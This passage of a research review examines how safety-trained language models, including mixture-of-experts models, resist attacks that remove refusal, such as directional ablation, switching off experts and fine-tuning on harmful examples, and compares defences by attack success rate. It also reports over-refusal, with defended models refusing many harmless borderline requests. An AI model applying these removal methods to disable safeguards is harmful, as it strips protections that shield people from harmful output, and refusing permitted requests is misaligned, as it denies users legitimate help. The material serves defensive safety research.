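At p = 0.3, removing the original refusal direction had little effect on refusal, but removing the recomputed one still made the model answer 73.5% of harmful requests. Training had apparently moved refusal to another single direction without spreading it. At p = 0.5 and above, removing the recomputed direction also stopped working. A defence tested only against the original direction would therefore have looked successful at p = 0.3. More frequent removal during training also made the model refuse more harmless requests, about half of them at p = 1.

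In their main comparison, Xie and colleagues report that removing a model's own refusal direction succeeded 92.5% of the time on the original Llama 3 and 0.2% of the time after training with p = 0.5. For Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 78.9% to zero. The training protected Llama 2 less. Removing the *original* direction stopped working entirely, but removing the trained model's own direction still succeeded 36.9% of the time, down from 90.4% before training. Refusal in Llama 2 seems to have partly moved to a new direction, as it did in Llama 3 at lower values of p.

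Xie and colleagues constructed directions in three other ways, but these also failed against the trained Llama 3, with success rates of at most 1.3%. General knowledge barely changed, but a score for conversation quality fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. Training without any ablation had already lowered that score to 6.28.

When Xie and colleagues left the harmful openings out of training, directional ablation still failed completely, but starting the model's answer with harmful words worked 83.7% of the time. The random removal therefore protects against directional ablation without the harmful openings, which are needed to protect against the second attack.

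Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training to stop refusal from moving, but directional ablation then succeeded 75.8% of the time. They found that directions computed during training were unstable and often failed to control refusal. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found similarly weak protection from ReFAT, an earlier defence that also trains models to refuse with the direction removed. On Qwen2.5 7B, average harm under directional ablation was 0.73 with ReFAT and 0.80 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

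### Removing one direction after another

If refusal moves when one direction is blocked, training could block each new direction as it appears. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, did this in up to ten rounds. In each round, they searched for a direction whose removal stopped the current model from refusing, added it to a list, and trained the model to refuse without any direction on the list. If the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the listed directions, the activation on harmful prompts becomes

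$$h' = h - QQ^{\top}h$$

On harmless prompts they removed nothing and kept the model's predictions close to the original's.

A comparison version of Llama 3 lost only the newest direction in each round of training and could go back to using the older ones. Removing all ten directions raised this version's attack success rate from 0 to 97%. In the version trained with every listed direction removed, the rate rose to only 1%. This is strong evidence of directional redundancy, because the two versions differed only in how many directions training removed.

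In both versions, five of the ten directions each triggered noticeable refusal of harmless requests when added to the activations. Finding several directions that trigger refusal is therefore poor evidence that the others would preserve refusal if one were removed, as the concept cones in ordinary models also showed.

It is less clear what carries refusal once the listed directions are removed. The last five directions were hardly active on harmful prompts, and Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds taught the model nonlinear mechanisms that a search for directions cannot find. The protection is also incomplete. When they used gradient descent to search the finished Llama 3 for a new direction, removing it succeeded 17% of the time.

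Coalson and Hong also tested other defences. The table gives attack success rates averaged over two ways of finding the direction: the ordinary difference of averages and the gradient search. Latent adversarial training, explained below, adds noise to activations.

| Model | No added defence | Refusal training with harmful openings | Random removal of one direction | Latent adversarial training | Removal of successive directions |
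|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65.0% | 3.8% | 1.8% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 9.0% | 26.8% | 37.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92.0% | 3.0% | 11.0% | 46.8% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.0% | 32.5% | 7.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training that never removed the refusal direction did about as well on average as training with random removal, and better in two of the four models. In Xie and colleagues' own experiments, the same kind of training gave Llama 3 almost no protection.

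Over-refusal probably explains much of this conflict. Coalson and Hong asked each model 50 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Ordinary refusal training reduced compliance from 72% to 30% in Llama 2, from 98% to 26% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 40% in Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2 9B, the model this training protected least, still complied with every question. A model that refuses most borderline requests must lose a lot of refusal before it starts answering harmful ones. By contrast, Llama 3 still complied with 92% of these questions after training in which it lost successive directions, so its durability is harder to attribute to blanket refusal.

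### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed only the training data. ("Abliteration" is a common name for directional ablation built into a model's weights.) They suspected that short, formulaic refusals leave a concentrated signal that is easy to find, so they fine-tuned three models on 5,711 harmless examples and 4,289 harmful prompts paired with longer refusals. Each refusal gave a neutral overview of the topic, declined to help, and explained why.

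| Model | Refusal after ablation, original | Refusal after ablation, longer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

Before ablation, the three models trained on longer refusals refused every harmful request, and their MMLU scores were 0.6 to 1.3 points lower than the originals'. Ablation then hurt their general performance more than usual. It lowered Llama 2's MMLU score by another 4.6 points, left only 89% of its answers coherent, and roughly doubled the smallest model's perplexity. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that refusal had become more entangled with the models' other abilities. If so, an attacker could still remove refusal, but would get a worse model.

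They also argue that longer refusals spread the safety signal over many dimensions, and support this by measuring the distance between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Ablation shortened this distance by 38% in the original 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 13% in the retrained one. But this distance predicts refusal poorly. After ablation, it was 83 in the original Llama 2 and 61 in the retrained version, yet the original refused 21% of harmful requests and the retrained version refused 93%.

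A change in timing could explain the result just as well. The attack computes its direction from activations at the end of the prompt, when an ordinary model is about to begin a refusal. A model trained on longer refusals is about to begin a neutral overview, and may not commit to refusing until several sentences later. Its refusal could still depend on a single direction that is easiest to detect mid-answer, but the attack doesn't use activations from there. Abu Shairah and colleagues also had no comparison model trained on short refusals to the same prompts, so they can't separate the effect of length from that of extra safety training.

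### Noise in the activations

Dropout adds random noise to a network. Latent adversarial training instead adds the most damaging noise it can find to the network's internal activations, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. If f is the part of the network before the noise and g the part after it, training minimises

$$\sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

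where x_i is a training input, y_i is the desired output, δ_i is the noise and ε limits its size. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, applied this to the fourth layer of Llama 2 7B. They expected the noise to disperse refusal. For comparison, they used the original model and a version trained with noise in its input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer.

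They took the differences between activations on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and measured how much of the variation lay along a few directions. After latent adversarial training, the two strongest directions held about 74% of the variation, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% in the version with noisy embeddings. Most of the increase came from the second direction, whose share rose from 5% to about 20%. This concentration resembles the condensation that Zhang and Xu saw with dropout, where noise also led a network to use fewer distinct directions, but the two kinds of noise are too different for one result to confirm the other.

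Abbas and colleagues then removed a refusal direction from each model, either the model's own or one taken from another version. The table shows how often each model still refused harmful requests.

| Model | Own direction removed | Original model's direction removed | Direction from latent adversarial training removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Noise in the embeddings | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
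| Noise in the fourth layer | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues emphasise that latent adversarial training left the model more vulnerable to removal of its own direction than the original was, but the difference between 16.9% and 20.4% is small and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. In the other columns, where all three models lost the same direction, the one with latent adversarial training refused most often. It did poorly in the first column because its own direction is the most effective of the three at removing refusal, probably because a concentrated signal is easier to estimate. The training noise may therefore make refusal slightly harder to remove with any given direction, while also giving attackers a more effective direction to use.

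Other groups' results vary too widely to settle the matter, and they come from a later variant that aims the noise at specific harmful behaviours. With Llama 3, removing the ordinary refusal direction succeeded 91% of the time in Xie and colleagues' tests and 51.5% of the time in Coalson and Hong's. With Gemma 2 9B, it never succeeded. In Brugere and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5 7B, the training lowered average harm under directional ablation from 0.80 to 0.61. It nearly eliminated harm in a small Llama model, but that model refused 86% of harmless requests.

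### Which kind of redundancy each method builds

None of the five studies behind these methods reports a fine-tuning attack, and Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks. The only ways of removing refusal left to consider here are the two kinds of ablation.

| Training | Redundancy it seems to build | Component ablation | Directional ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head dropout | Component | Harder, but with no control for extra refusal training | Not tested |
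| Random removal of one direction | Directional if removal is frequent; otherwise refusal moves | Not tested | Much harder in most models |
| Removal of successive directions | Directional, and probably component | Harder | Much harder |
| Longer refusals | Unknown | Not tested | Much harder, but with no control for extra refusal training |
| Latent adversarial training | No clear gain; the signal becomes more concentrated | Not tested | Anything from no protection to almost complete protection |

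Passing the directional test doesn't prove that a model has several refusal directions. Brugere and colleagues designed a defence that makes activations on harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the refusal direction, so that an attacker who compares averages gets a poor estimate of it. On Qwen2.5 7B, this cut average harm under directional ablation from 0.80 to 0.05, with little change in how often the model refused harmless requests. The defence doesn't need additional refusal directions to work. Longer refusals may also make the direction harder to estimate. A stronger test is to search the defended model for a new direction with gradient descent, as Coalson and Hong did. Brugere and colleagues didn't try this on their defence.

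Coalson and Hong also tested component ablation. Following Wei and colleagues, they switched off increasing numbers of neurons that mattered for harmful prompts but not for harmless ones. In three of four original models, attack success reached at least 85% before general accuracy had fallen by 8%. After training without successive directions, no model passed 85% attack success until accuracy had fallen by about 19%.

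Directional and component redundancy can therefore increase together, even though the training didn't switch off any neurons. A plausible reason is that some neurons must write to each new direction, and they needn't be the ones that wrote to the old one. Head dropout is less likely to increase directional redundancy along with component redundancy, because it favours heads that share a direction.

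## Load balancing and refusal in mixture-of-experts models

If safety training concentrates refusal in a few of a model's experts, an attacker could disable it by switching those experts off. Load balancing evens out how many tokens each expert handles, but in theory refusal could still depend on only a few of them.

The evidence on whether load balancing spreads refusal across experts is indirect. Of the experiments below, those that vary the balancing loss don't report how it affects refusal, and those that measure refusal use finished models without varying the balancing.

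### What happens without a balancing loss

In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) trained otherwise identical models with and without the balancing loss. Without it, the router in the first layer initially sent every token to the same expert. It later began to use a second, but the rest stayed almost idle, as "dead weights" that took up memory. After a few billion training tokens, the balanced model was already better at predicting text. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore kept the loss, at a strength of 0.01, for the finished OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer and sends each token to 8 of them.

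When two experts process nearly all of a layer's tokens, refusal can't spread across many experts in that layer. Load balancing removes this obstacle without stopping experts from specialising. Muennighoff and colleagues worried that it might prevent specialisation, but they found that OLMoE's experts specialised in particular subjects and vocabulary. A balanced model could also have experts that specialise in harmful requests.

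Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Bag of Tricks for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, measured what such models lose when an expert is missing. For their benchmark, MoE-Bench, they pretrained small models of OLMoE's design with and without the balancing loss. They measured how evenly each model used its experts by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where p_i is the share of routing choices that go to expert i. The quantity $2^H$ is easier to read, since it gives the number of equally used experts that would have the same entropy. Qiu and colleagues then removed the least-used expert from every layer and recorded the drop in average accuracy on reasoning tests.

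| Experts used per token | Equally used experts, with balancing | Equally used experts, without | Accuracy lost, with balancing | Accuracy lost, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 2.3 points | 4.4 points |
| 4 of 16 | 14.9 | 9.5 | 3.0 points | 5.4 points |
| 8 of 32 | 28.7 | 16.3 | 3.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 16 of 64 | 57.9 | 28.6 | 3.1 points | 4.0 points |

The last two columns show that losing the least-used expert did more damage in a lopsided model than in a balanced one, which is surprising because that expert handles very few tokens in a lopsided model. One explanation is that balanced experts overlap more in function, so others can compensate for a missing one. This would agree with *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, which concluded that the standard balancing loss increases redundancy between experts.

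The differences may also be partly noise. These models were so small that they scored about 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers, and Qiu and colleagues describe the accuracy losses as relatively stable across settings. They also removed the experts that the router used least, whereas an attacker would look for the ones that matter most to refusal.

MoE-Bench includes safety scores only for different ways of fine-tuning, such as freezing the router or the experts. Qiu and colleagues report no safety scores comparing models pretrained with and without the balancing loss.

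One of Qiu and colleagues' fine-tuning results is still relevant, because models learn to refuse mainly during fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned OLMoE for 15 passes over a small set of example conversations, its use of experts became more even at first, then less even. The accuracy lost by removing each layer's least-used expert rose from 2.7 to 7.9 points. Post-training may therefore undo some of the overlap between experts that balancing created in pretraining.

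### How much refusal depends on a few experts

The best-known evidence of concentration comes from Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEX*. They recorded which experts were busiest on plain harmful requests and on disguised versions meant to get past refusal. They treated experts that were among the busiest only on the plain requests as candidates for producing refusals. To reduce the effect of chance, they repeated the count on several random samples and kept the experts that qualified every time. They then switched these experts off, so that the router had to choose others.

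| Model | Routed experts in total | Experts switched off | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 12 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 1,440 | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 1,728 | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 256 | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

The paper's headline figure for Qwen3, a 22% drop, is in percentage points. Without the 12 experts, 0.2% of its total, Qwen3 refused 23.5% less often. That is a far larger drop than would be expected if refusal were spread evenly across experts, but more than three quarters of the refusals remained. Either the rest of the model can produce most refusals without these experts, or the search missed other important ones.

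Lai and colleagues did not run a control in which they switched off the same number of equally busy experts, chosen at random. Their method favours busy experts, and losing those might disrupt almost any behaviour. They also found that harmless requests activate much the same experts as plain harmful ones, and they did not exclude experts that were busy on both, so some of the 12 may be general-purpose. The choice of experts did matter, though. Without the repeated sampling, their method picked 15 experts in Qwen3, and switching those off lowered the refusal rate by only 7 points.

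The paper doesn't say how developers balanced any of the four models, so its results can't show whether one balancing method leaves refusal more concentrated than another.

In a course project, *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) describes safety-relevant routing as distributed, which sounds like the opposite conclusion. Siddiky compared Mixtral's routing on 10 harmful and 10 harmless prompts and found that the model used 216 of its 256 experts about equally often on both.

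Siddiky then switched off the five experts whose use was most clearly skewed towards *harmless* prompts. Mixtral's refusals fell from 24 to 14 out of 100 harmful prompts. In a second test, Siddiky instead chose five experts by how strongly their routing weights affected the model's prediction loss, and refusals fell from 34 to 22.

Both tests are noisy. The unmodified model's number of refusals differed by 10 between the two runs, about as much as the effects. In the first test, 18 refusals turned into answers and 8 answers turned into refusals. If switching off the experts had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the second test's 15 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time. Siddiky did not test randomly chosen experts either.

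The two papers report fairly similar numbers but describe them differently. In Mixtral, switching off two experts reduced refusals by 28% in Lai and colleagues' test, and switching off five reduced them by 42% and 35% in Siddiky's two tests. In all three tests, the model still refused at more than half its original rate. Some experts matter much more to refusal than others, but no small group found so far accounts for all of it.

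Mixtral also shows that refusals can fall when a few experts are removed, even if the model uses its experts fairly evenly. On Siddiky's harmful prompts, the average layer spread its tokens as widely as if it had used 6.9 of its 8 experts equally. In the other study, switching off two of the 256 experts reduced refusals by more than a quarter. However, Mixtral's experts are large, and each handles about a quarter of the tokens in its layer, so switching off even one disrupts the model considerably.

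### Steering with a single expert

*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) measured whether the output of a single expert in Mixtral, OLMoE and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B contains a usable refusal direction. This differs from switching an expert off, which shows whether the model depends on it.

As a benchmark, they computed the refusal direction from the full output of one layer and subtracted it from the residual stream while the model ran. This method subtracts a fixed amount of the direction, whereas directional ablation removes only as much as is present. The models then answered between 66% and 94% of harmful requests, depending on the model and system prompt. Dividing the work among experts gave the models no obvious protection. This is expected in theory, because all the experts in a layer write to the same stream.

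Marbut and colleagues then computed directions from the outputs of individual experts. At the layer and token position that the full-layer method had used, the direction from the best single expert achieved on average 54% of the full method's success rate. When they could choose an expert from any layer, the average was 78%.

These percentages overstate the effect because they include harmful requests that the unmodified models would have answered anyway. Mixtral, for example, answered 46% of the harmful requests with no system prompt and no intervention. The single-expert method at the fixed location left this rate essentially unchanged but still counts as achieving 49% of the full effect. Subtracting each model's original rate lowers the two averages to about 45% and 73%.

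The models also varied widely around this lower average. At the fixed location, a single expert's direction produced about 90% or more of the full effect in OLMoE, between 16% and 65% in GPT-OSS, and none in Mixtral.

The OLMoE result could arise without one expert producing nearly all of the model's refusals. An expert reads a residual stream that may already carry a refusal signal from earlier layers, and it can pass that signal on without being its source. Marbut and colleagues also ran every token through every expert, including those the router would not have chosen, and tuned the strength of the subtraction. A likelier explanation is that many of OLMoE's experts write in similar directions, so any of them can reveal the direction they share. In that case, the model would have component redundancy but not directional redundancy.

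In the other two models, much of the signal at the chosen layer came from outside the experts, from attention or earlier layers. System prompts that told the model to be safe seemed to increase this share. On average, methods based on experts at the fixed location achieved 76% of the full success rate without such a prompt and just under half with one. Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention handles refusals that follow from written instructions, while the experts handle refusals learned in training. Load balancing acts only on the experts, so it could spread at most part of the refusal mechanism.

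Marbut and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the usual way of finding "safety experts", which is to look for experts that the router uses more on one kind of prompt than another. Experts with a large difference in use gave better steering directions than other experts in GPT-OSS, but not in Mixtral or OLMoE. Even in GPT-OSS, use looked concentrated mainly because the researchers counted only the router's first choice for each token. The router gives nearly equal weight to the four experts it chooses, and most of the concentration disappeared when all four were counted.

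Lai et al. and Siddiky relied largely on differences in expert use, so they may have missed the experts that matter most for refusal. If so, refusal could be more concentrated than their figures suggest.

### Safety training that bypasses unsafe experts

Safety training can also make refusal depend on the router. Suppose a disguised harmful request normally goes to expert A, which helps answer it, while expert B tends to refuse such requests. Training can reduce the loss by correcting A or by teaching the router to send the request to B. The second solution leaves A unchanged. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, call this an alignment shortcut. Load balancing would do little to prevent it if such requests make up a small share of the tokens, because moving them would hardly change the load on either expert.

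To test for the shortcut, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned all of OLMoE's weights to refuse three kinds of disguised request. The share of safe responses rose from 10–47% to at least 99%. When they then made the fine-tuned model process each prompt with the experts that the original model would have chosen, the share fell to 54–61%. Fine-tuning had therefore improved the experts somewhat, but much of the gain depended on the new routing.

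The shortcut may not explain the whole drop. Fine-tuning adjusted the experts and the router together, so the new experts might work poorly with the old routing even if training had corrected them. The change in routing was also modest. The suspect experts handled 15% to 18% less of the disguised requests than before.

Liang and colleagues' alternative, RASA, alternates between training the experts and training the router:

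1. It compares disguised requests that the model answers with plain versions that it refuses, and selects the experts that are more active on the disguised ones.
2. It freezes the router and trains only the selected experts, about 10% to 15% of each layer, to refuse the disguised requests.
3. It freezes the experts and trains the router to treat disguised requests like their plain versions.

The resulting OLMoE responded safely to all the disguised requests in this test, and to 94–96% of them under the original routing. The test favours RASA because its experts learned to refuse while the router was frozen and the final routing stayed close to the original.

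Two further tests are more informative and show that most of the improvement came from the experts. Undoing RASA's changes to the selected experts, but not to the router, lowered the share of safe responses from 100% to 31%. Copying the retrained experts into the original model raised its share from 10% to 74%. As a control, Liang and colleagues restored the same number of randomly chosen experts and still got 92% safe responses, but this is weak evidence because RASA had not changed most of those experts.

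RASA adds refusal to the experts that were helping to answer harmful requests. It doesn't spread refusal evenly, and these results suggest that an even spread isn't necessary. Training every weight made the models refuse 50% to 97% of harmless requests that sound sensitive, compared with 9% to 24% after RASA.

The shortcut matters for durability because anyone with a model's weights can change its routing. Routing could not bypass refusal trained into a shared expert, which processes every token. In unlearning, the same shortcut could leave a capability intact in experts that the router has learned to avoid.

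### Spreading refusal over selected experts

In *MESA*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to give more experts a role in refusal without damaging the model's other abilities. They tested their method on DeepSeek-V2-Lite (16 billion parameters) and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

MESA first runs the original model on 500 safety examples and 500 general ones, and ranks the experts by use. An expert's rank f runs from 0 for the busiest to 100 for the least used. The method then assigns each expert a training cost:

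$$C(f) = \frac{1}{(f+\alpha)(100-f)^2}$$

Sun and colleagues set α to 20 for DeepSeek, which gives experts at rank 20 the lowest penalty. The penalty is 1.28 times as high for the busiest expert and 23 times as high for one at rank 90. For Qwen3 they set α to 10, which moves the lowest penalty to about rank 27.

The formula reflects early trials. The experts used most on safety examples already handled those examples well and had little to gain from training, while training rarely used experts did serious damage to the model's general ability. A theorem in the paper supports avoiding rarely used experts, but it assumes most of what it needs to prove, namely that experts become sharply more fragile the less the model uses them.

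Choosing only the cheapest experts could disrupt the model's routing, so MESA also takes account of how much the original model used each one. It looks for a distribution π over experts that minimises

$$\sum_i \pi_i C_i + \varepsilon \sum_i \pi_i \log\frac{\pi_i}{P_i}$$

where P_i is the original share of use of expert i and ε sets the balance between the two terms. Apart from rescaling to keep certain totals fixed, the solution is proportional to $P_i e^{-C_i/\varepsilon}$, so it favours experts that are both cheap and well used. MESA trains the top 15% of experts in DeepSeek and the top 10% in Qwen3.

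MESA trains the router at the same time, with different targets for safety and general examples. For safety examples, the target is a similar compromise between low-cost experts and the original routing. For general examples, MESA sets every cost to zero, so the target is the original routing. Ordinary load balancing only counts tokens, so it can't treat safety and general examples differently.

Sun and colleagues compared MESA with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. In the table, WildJailbreak and Strata contain disguised harmful requests, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and HumanEval tests programming.

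| Model | Safe responses, WildJailbreak | Safe responses, Strata | Correct, GSM8K | Correct, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, original | 43.4% | 70.5% | 56.0% | 42.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.7% | 92.0% | 16.2% | 31.1% |
| MESA | 90.9% | 95.0% | 66.1% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 75.3% | 88.0% | 96.7% | 92.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.0% | 88.5% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
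| MESA | 97.7% | 99.0% | 96.4% | 94.5% |

(The paper's introduction attributes the 90.9% to Strata.) MESA did better than ordinary fine-tuning on all four tests in both models. MESA still lowered Qwen3's scores by about 5 points on a test of graduate-level science and 6 on a second programming test.

Training only selected experts and using routing targets both helped preserve general ability. When Sun and colleagues trained every expert in DeepSeek, its GSM8K score fell to 8%. When they trained only the selected experts and the router, without routing targets, DeepSeek scored 61% but Qwen3 only 49%. Adding the targets raised Qwen3's score to 96%, so keeping general text on its usual routes seems to have been essential for that model.

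Some of the gap between MESA and ordinary fine-tuning may come from the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning also trained the models on answers to general requests. Those answers had no reasoning steps, so training on them could have hurt the models' performance in mathematics. According to the paper's formula, MESA learns answers only from the safety examples and uses the general examples only to train the router.

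Sun and colleagues tested whether refusal had become less dependent on a few experts by switching off either random experts or the 5 or 10 most active on safety examples. In most settings, switching off the most active experts reduced safety more than switching off random ones. This partly supplies the control missing from *SAFEX* and suggests that safety does depend disproportionately on a few experts. Models trained with MESA usually remained safer than both the originals and models trained with a method that strengthens only the experts *SAFEX* identifies. The advantage was clearest in DeepSeek, though the paper gives these results only as a chart.

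They left ordinary fine-tuning out of this comparison, so extra safety training could account for part of MESA's advantage over the original models. They also don't say whether they re-ranked the experts after training. If they used the original ranking, they may have switched off experts that the new model no longer relied on. Testing Xie and colleagues' defence with the original refusal direction was misleading in the same way at moderate settings.

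Sun and colleagues also offer changes in routing as evidence that MESA spread refusal. After training, the experts used most on Strata overlapped less with the original safety experts and more with those used most on programming problems. But Marbut and colleagues found that how often a router uses an expert is a poor guide to its role in refusal. Running a MESA-trained model with its original routing, as Liang and colleagues did with their own model, would show how much of its refusal depends on the new routes. Sun and colleagues report no such test, and they didn't try directional ablation. If the newly trained experts all write along the same refusal direction, removing it could still disable them all at once.

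## Whether spread refusal survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the model gives different answers, without removing anything as either kind of ablation does. A behaviour that survives the loss of half the components that produce it may therefore still be easy to train away.

The evidence is indirect. Several studies measure how much refusal is left after fine-tuning, and one varies weight decay in pretraining, but none varies a regularizer and then fine-tunes the model to remove refusal.

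### Why copies offer little protection

Suppose n copies contribute equally to the refusal signal, S = w₁ + … + wₙ, and the attacker's data call for no refusal at all, with a loss of ½S². The gradient with respect to every copy is then S. One step of gradient descent at learning rate η lowers each copy by ηS and the total by n times as much:

$$S_{t+1} = (1 - n\eta)\,S_t$$

At a learning rate of η = 0.01, a single copy takes 69 steps to lose half the signal, while ten copies take 7. The number of steps depends only on nη, the number of copies times the learning rate, so ten copies would also take 69 steps if the learning rate were a tenth as high. This is the simplest case of the earlier estimate for multi-layer circuits, where the advantage of fewer copies depended on depth and optimizer.

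Fine-tuning doesn't have to change every copy. If it can change only one of the ten, the total halves in 69 steps, because that copy goes from 0.1 to −0.4 and cancels part of the others' signal. The other nine are intact but no longer enough. Switching off the same copy instead would have left 90% of the signal.

Backups that stay dormant until other parts fail are a partial exception. A dormant copy contributes nothing, so it may receive little or no gradient until the active copies weaken. It should then become active and start to receive a gradient, so fine-tuning would take longer to remove refusal but would still remove it. Head dropout allowed Huang and colleagues' models to keep refusing after losing many heads, but those models haven't been tested against a fine-tuning attack.

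### Refusal in the first few words

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and others showed that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could undo a chat model's refusal training, and that even harmless data could weaken it. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) still describes a substantially lower refusal rate as a common result of adapting a model to a specialised field.

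One explanation, from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, is that safety training can achieve most of its effect by changing the first few words of an answer. Llama 2 7B began its answers to 96% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers forced the base model, which has had no safety training, to begin with a stock refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The two models' predictions on harmful answers also differed mainly in the first few words.

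Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples quickly removed most of the model's refusals. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22% after two steps, 76% after four and 88% after six. The usual loss for a token to which the model gives probability p is −log p, and its gradient with respect to that token's score has size 1 − p. If a refusing model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001, the gradient is close to its maximum of 1. Later tokens, which follow naturally from the first, might have a probability of 0.9 and a gradient of 0.1. Qi and colleagues measured the largest gradients on the first few tokens.

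They then tested whether protecting those tokens would preserve refusal. Their modified loss multiplies the gradient at token t by

$$2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_{\text{original}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_t)}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, the two π's are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give the token, and β_t sets how strongly to anchor it. The multiplier starts at 1. Once fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely, the multiplier falls to 0.02 if β_t is 2, but only to 0.89 if β_t is 0.1. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

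With this anchoring, the 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2's attack success rate to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% in ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma 7B the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. The models still learned harmless tasks, though Llama 2 reached 37% on school mathematics instead of 42%. A developer who offers fine-tuning as a service could use this defence, but an attacker who has the weights would leave it out.

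These results concern where refusal acts within an answer, not how many parts of the network produce it. Ten heads or ten directions could all act at the first token, where the gradient is largest. Teaching a model to refuse later in an answer might help more than spreading refusal across the network. Qi and colleagues tried this with 256 examples in which a harmful answer starts and then changes to a refusal. The model lost less refusal when fine-tuned on harmless data, but remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

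Later work has extended refusal further into the response. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly in total as standard training, and 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100. Such training seems to have an existing signal to build on, since *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harm grows clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. A model that has stopped refusing may therefore still detect that its answer is harmful.

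### Refusal trained into experts that are always active

Many recent mixture-of-experts models give each layer a shared expert, which processes every token alongside the experts that the router picks. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) gave extra safety training only to the shared experts. Load balancing doesn't apply to these experts, because their load never varies, so the study tests where safety training is placed rather than how load balancing affects refusal.

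Meng and colleagues froze each model and trained small add-on matrices for its shared experts, equal to 0.06% to 0.25% of the parameters. They used 41,251 pairs of answers and trained the model to raise the probability of the safer answer in each pair relative to the other. A variant, SEAL++, also penalised changes to neurons that already responded differently to harmful prompts. Average scores on five general tests fell by at most 1.4 points.

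They then fine-tuned all the weights on 300 harmful examples. The table gives the attack success rate on plain harmful requests before and after this fine-tuning.

| Model | Original | SEAL | SEAL++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% → 86.9% | 15.6% → 74.3% | 13.1% → 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 61.3% → 94.1% | 8.5% → 86.5% | 9.9% → 87.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% → 77.8% | 2.4% → 48.9% | 1.8% → 58.5% |
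| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.8% → 53.2% | 1.1% → 47.1% | 1.7% → 33.8% |

The models defended with SEAL were safer after fine-tuning in every case, but they also started out safer. Fine-tuning on 300 examples raised the attack success rate on DeepSeek by 78 points with SEAL and by 33 without it, which erased most of the protection SEAL had added. GLM kept much more of that protection. The same safety training elsewhere in the network might have worked as well, but Meng and colleagues report no fine-tuning attack on a model trained that way.

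A shared expert should, if anything, be more exposed to fine-tuning than a routed one, because every token in the attacker's data contributes to its gradient. When Meng and colleagues safety-trained the shared experts in Qwen1.5-MoE, the model's learned preference for safer answers reached a score of 5.3, compared with 3.3 when they trained about as many weights in routed experts. Whatever made refusal easier to train into the shared experts probably also makes it easier to remove by fine-tuning.

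The always-active placement helps more clearly against component ablation. In a separate test, Meng and colleagues switched off neurons in the shared experts, the routed experts or both that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Each cell gives the attack success rate for the original model, then for SEAL.

| Model | Shared neurons off | Routed neurons off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|
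| Qwen1.5-MoE | 32.4%, 19.7% | 39.4%, 14.8% | 26.3%, 17.7% |
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 60.3%, 21.1% | 74.2%, 13.8% | 73.7%, 18.2% |
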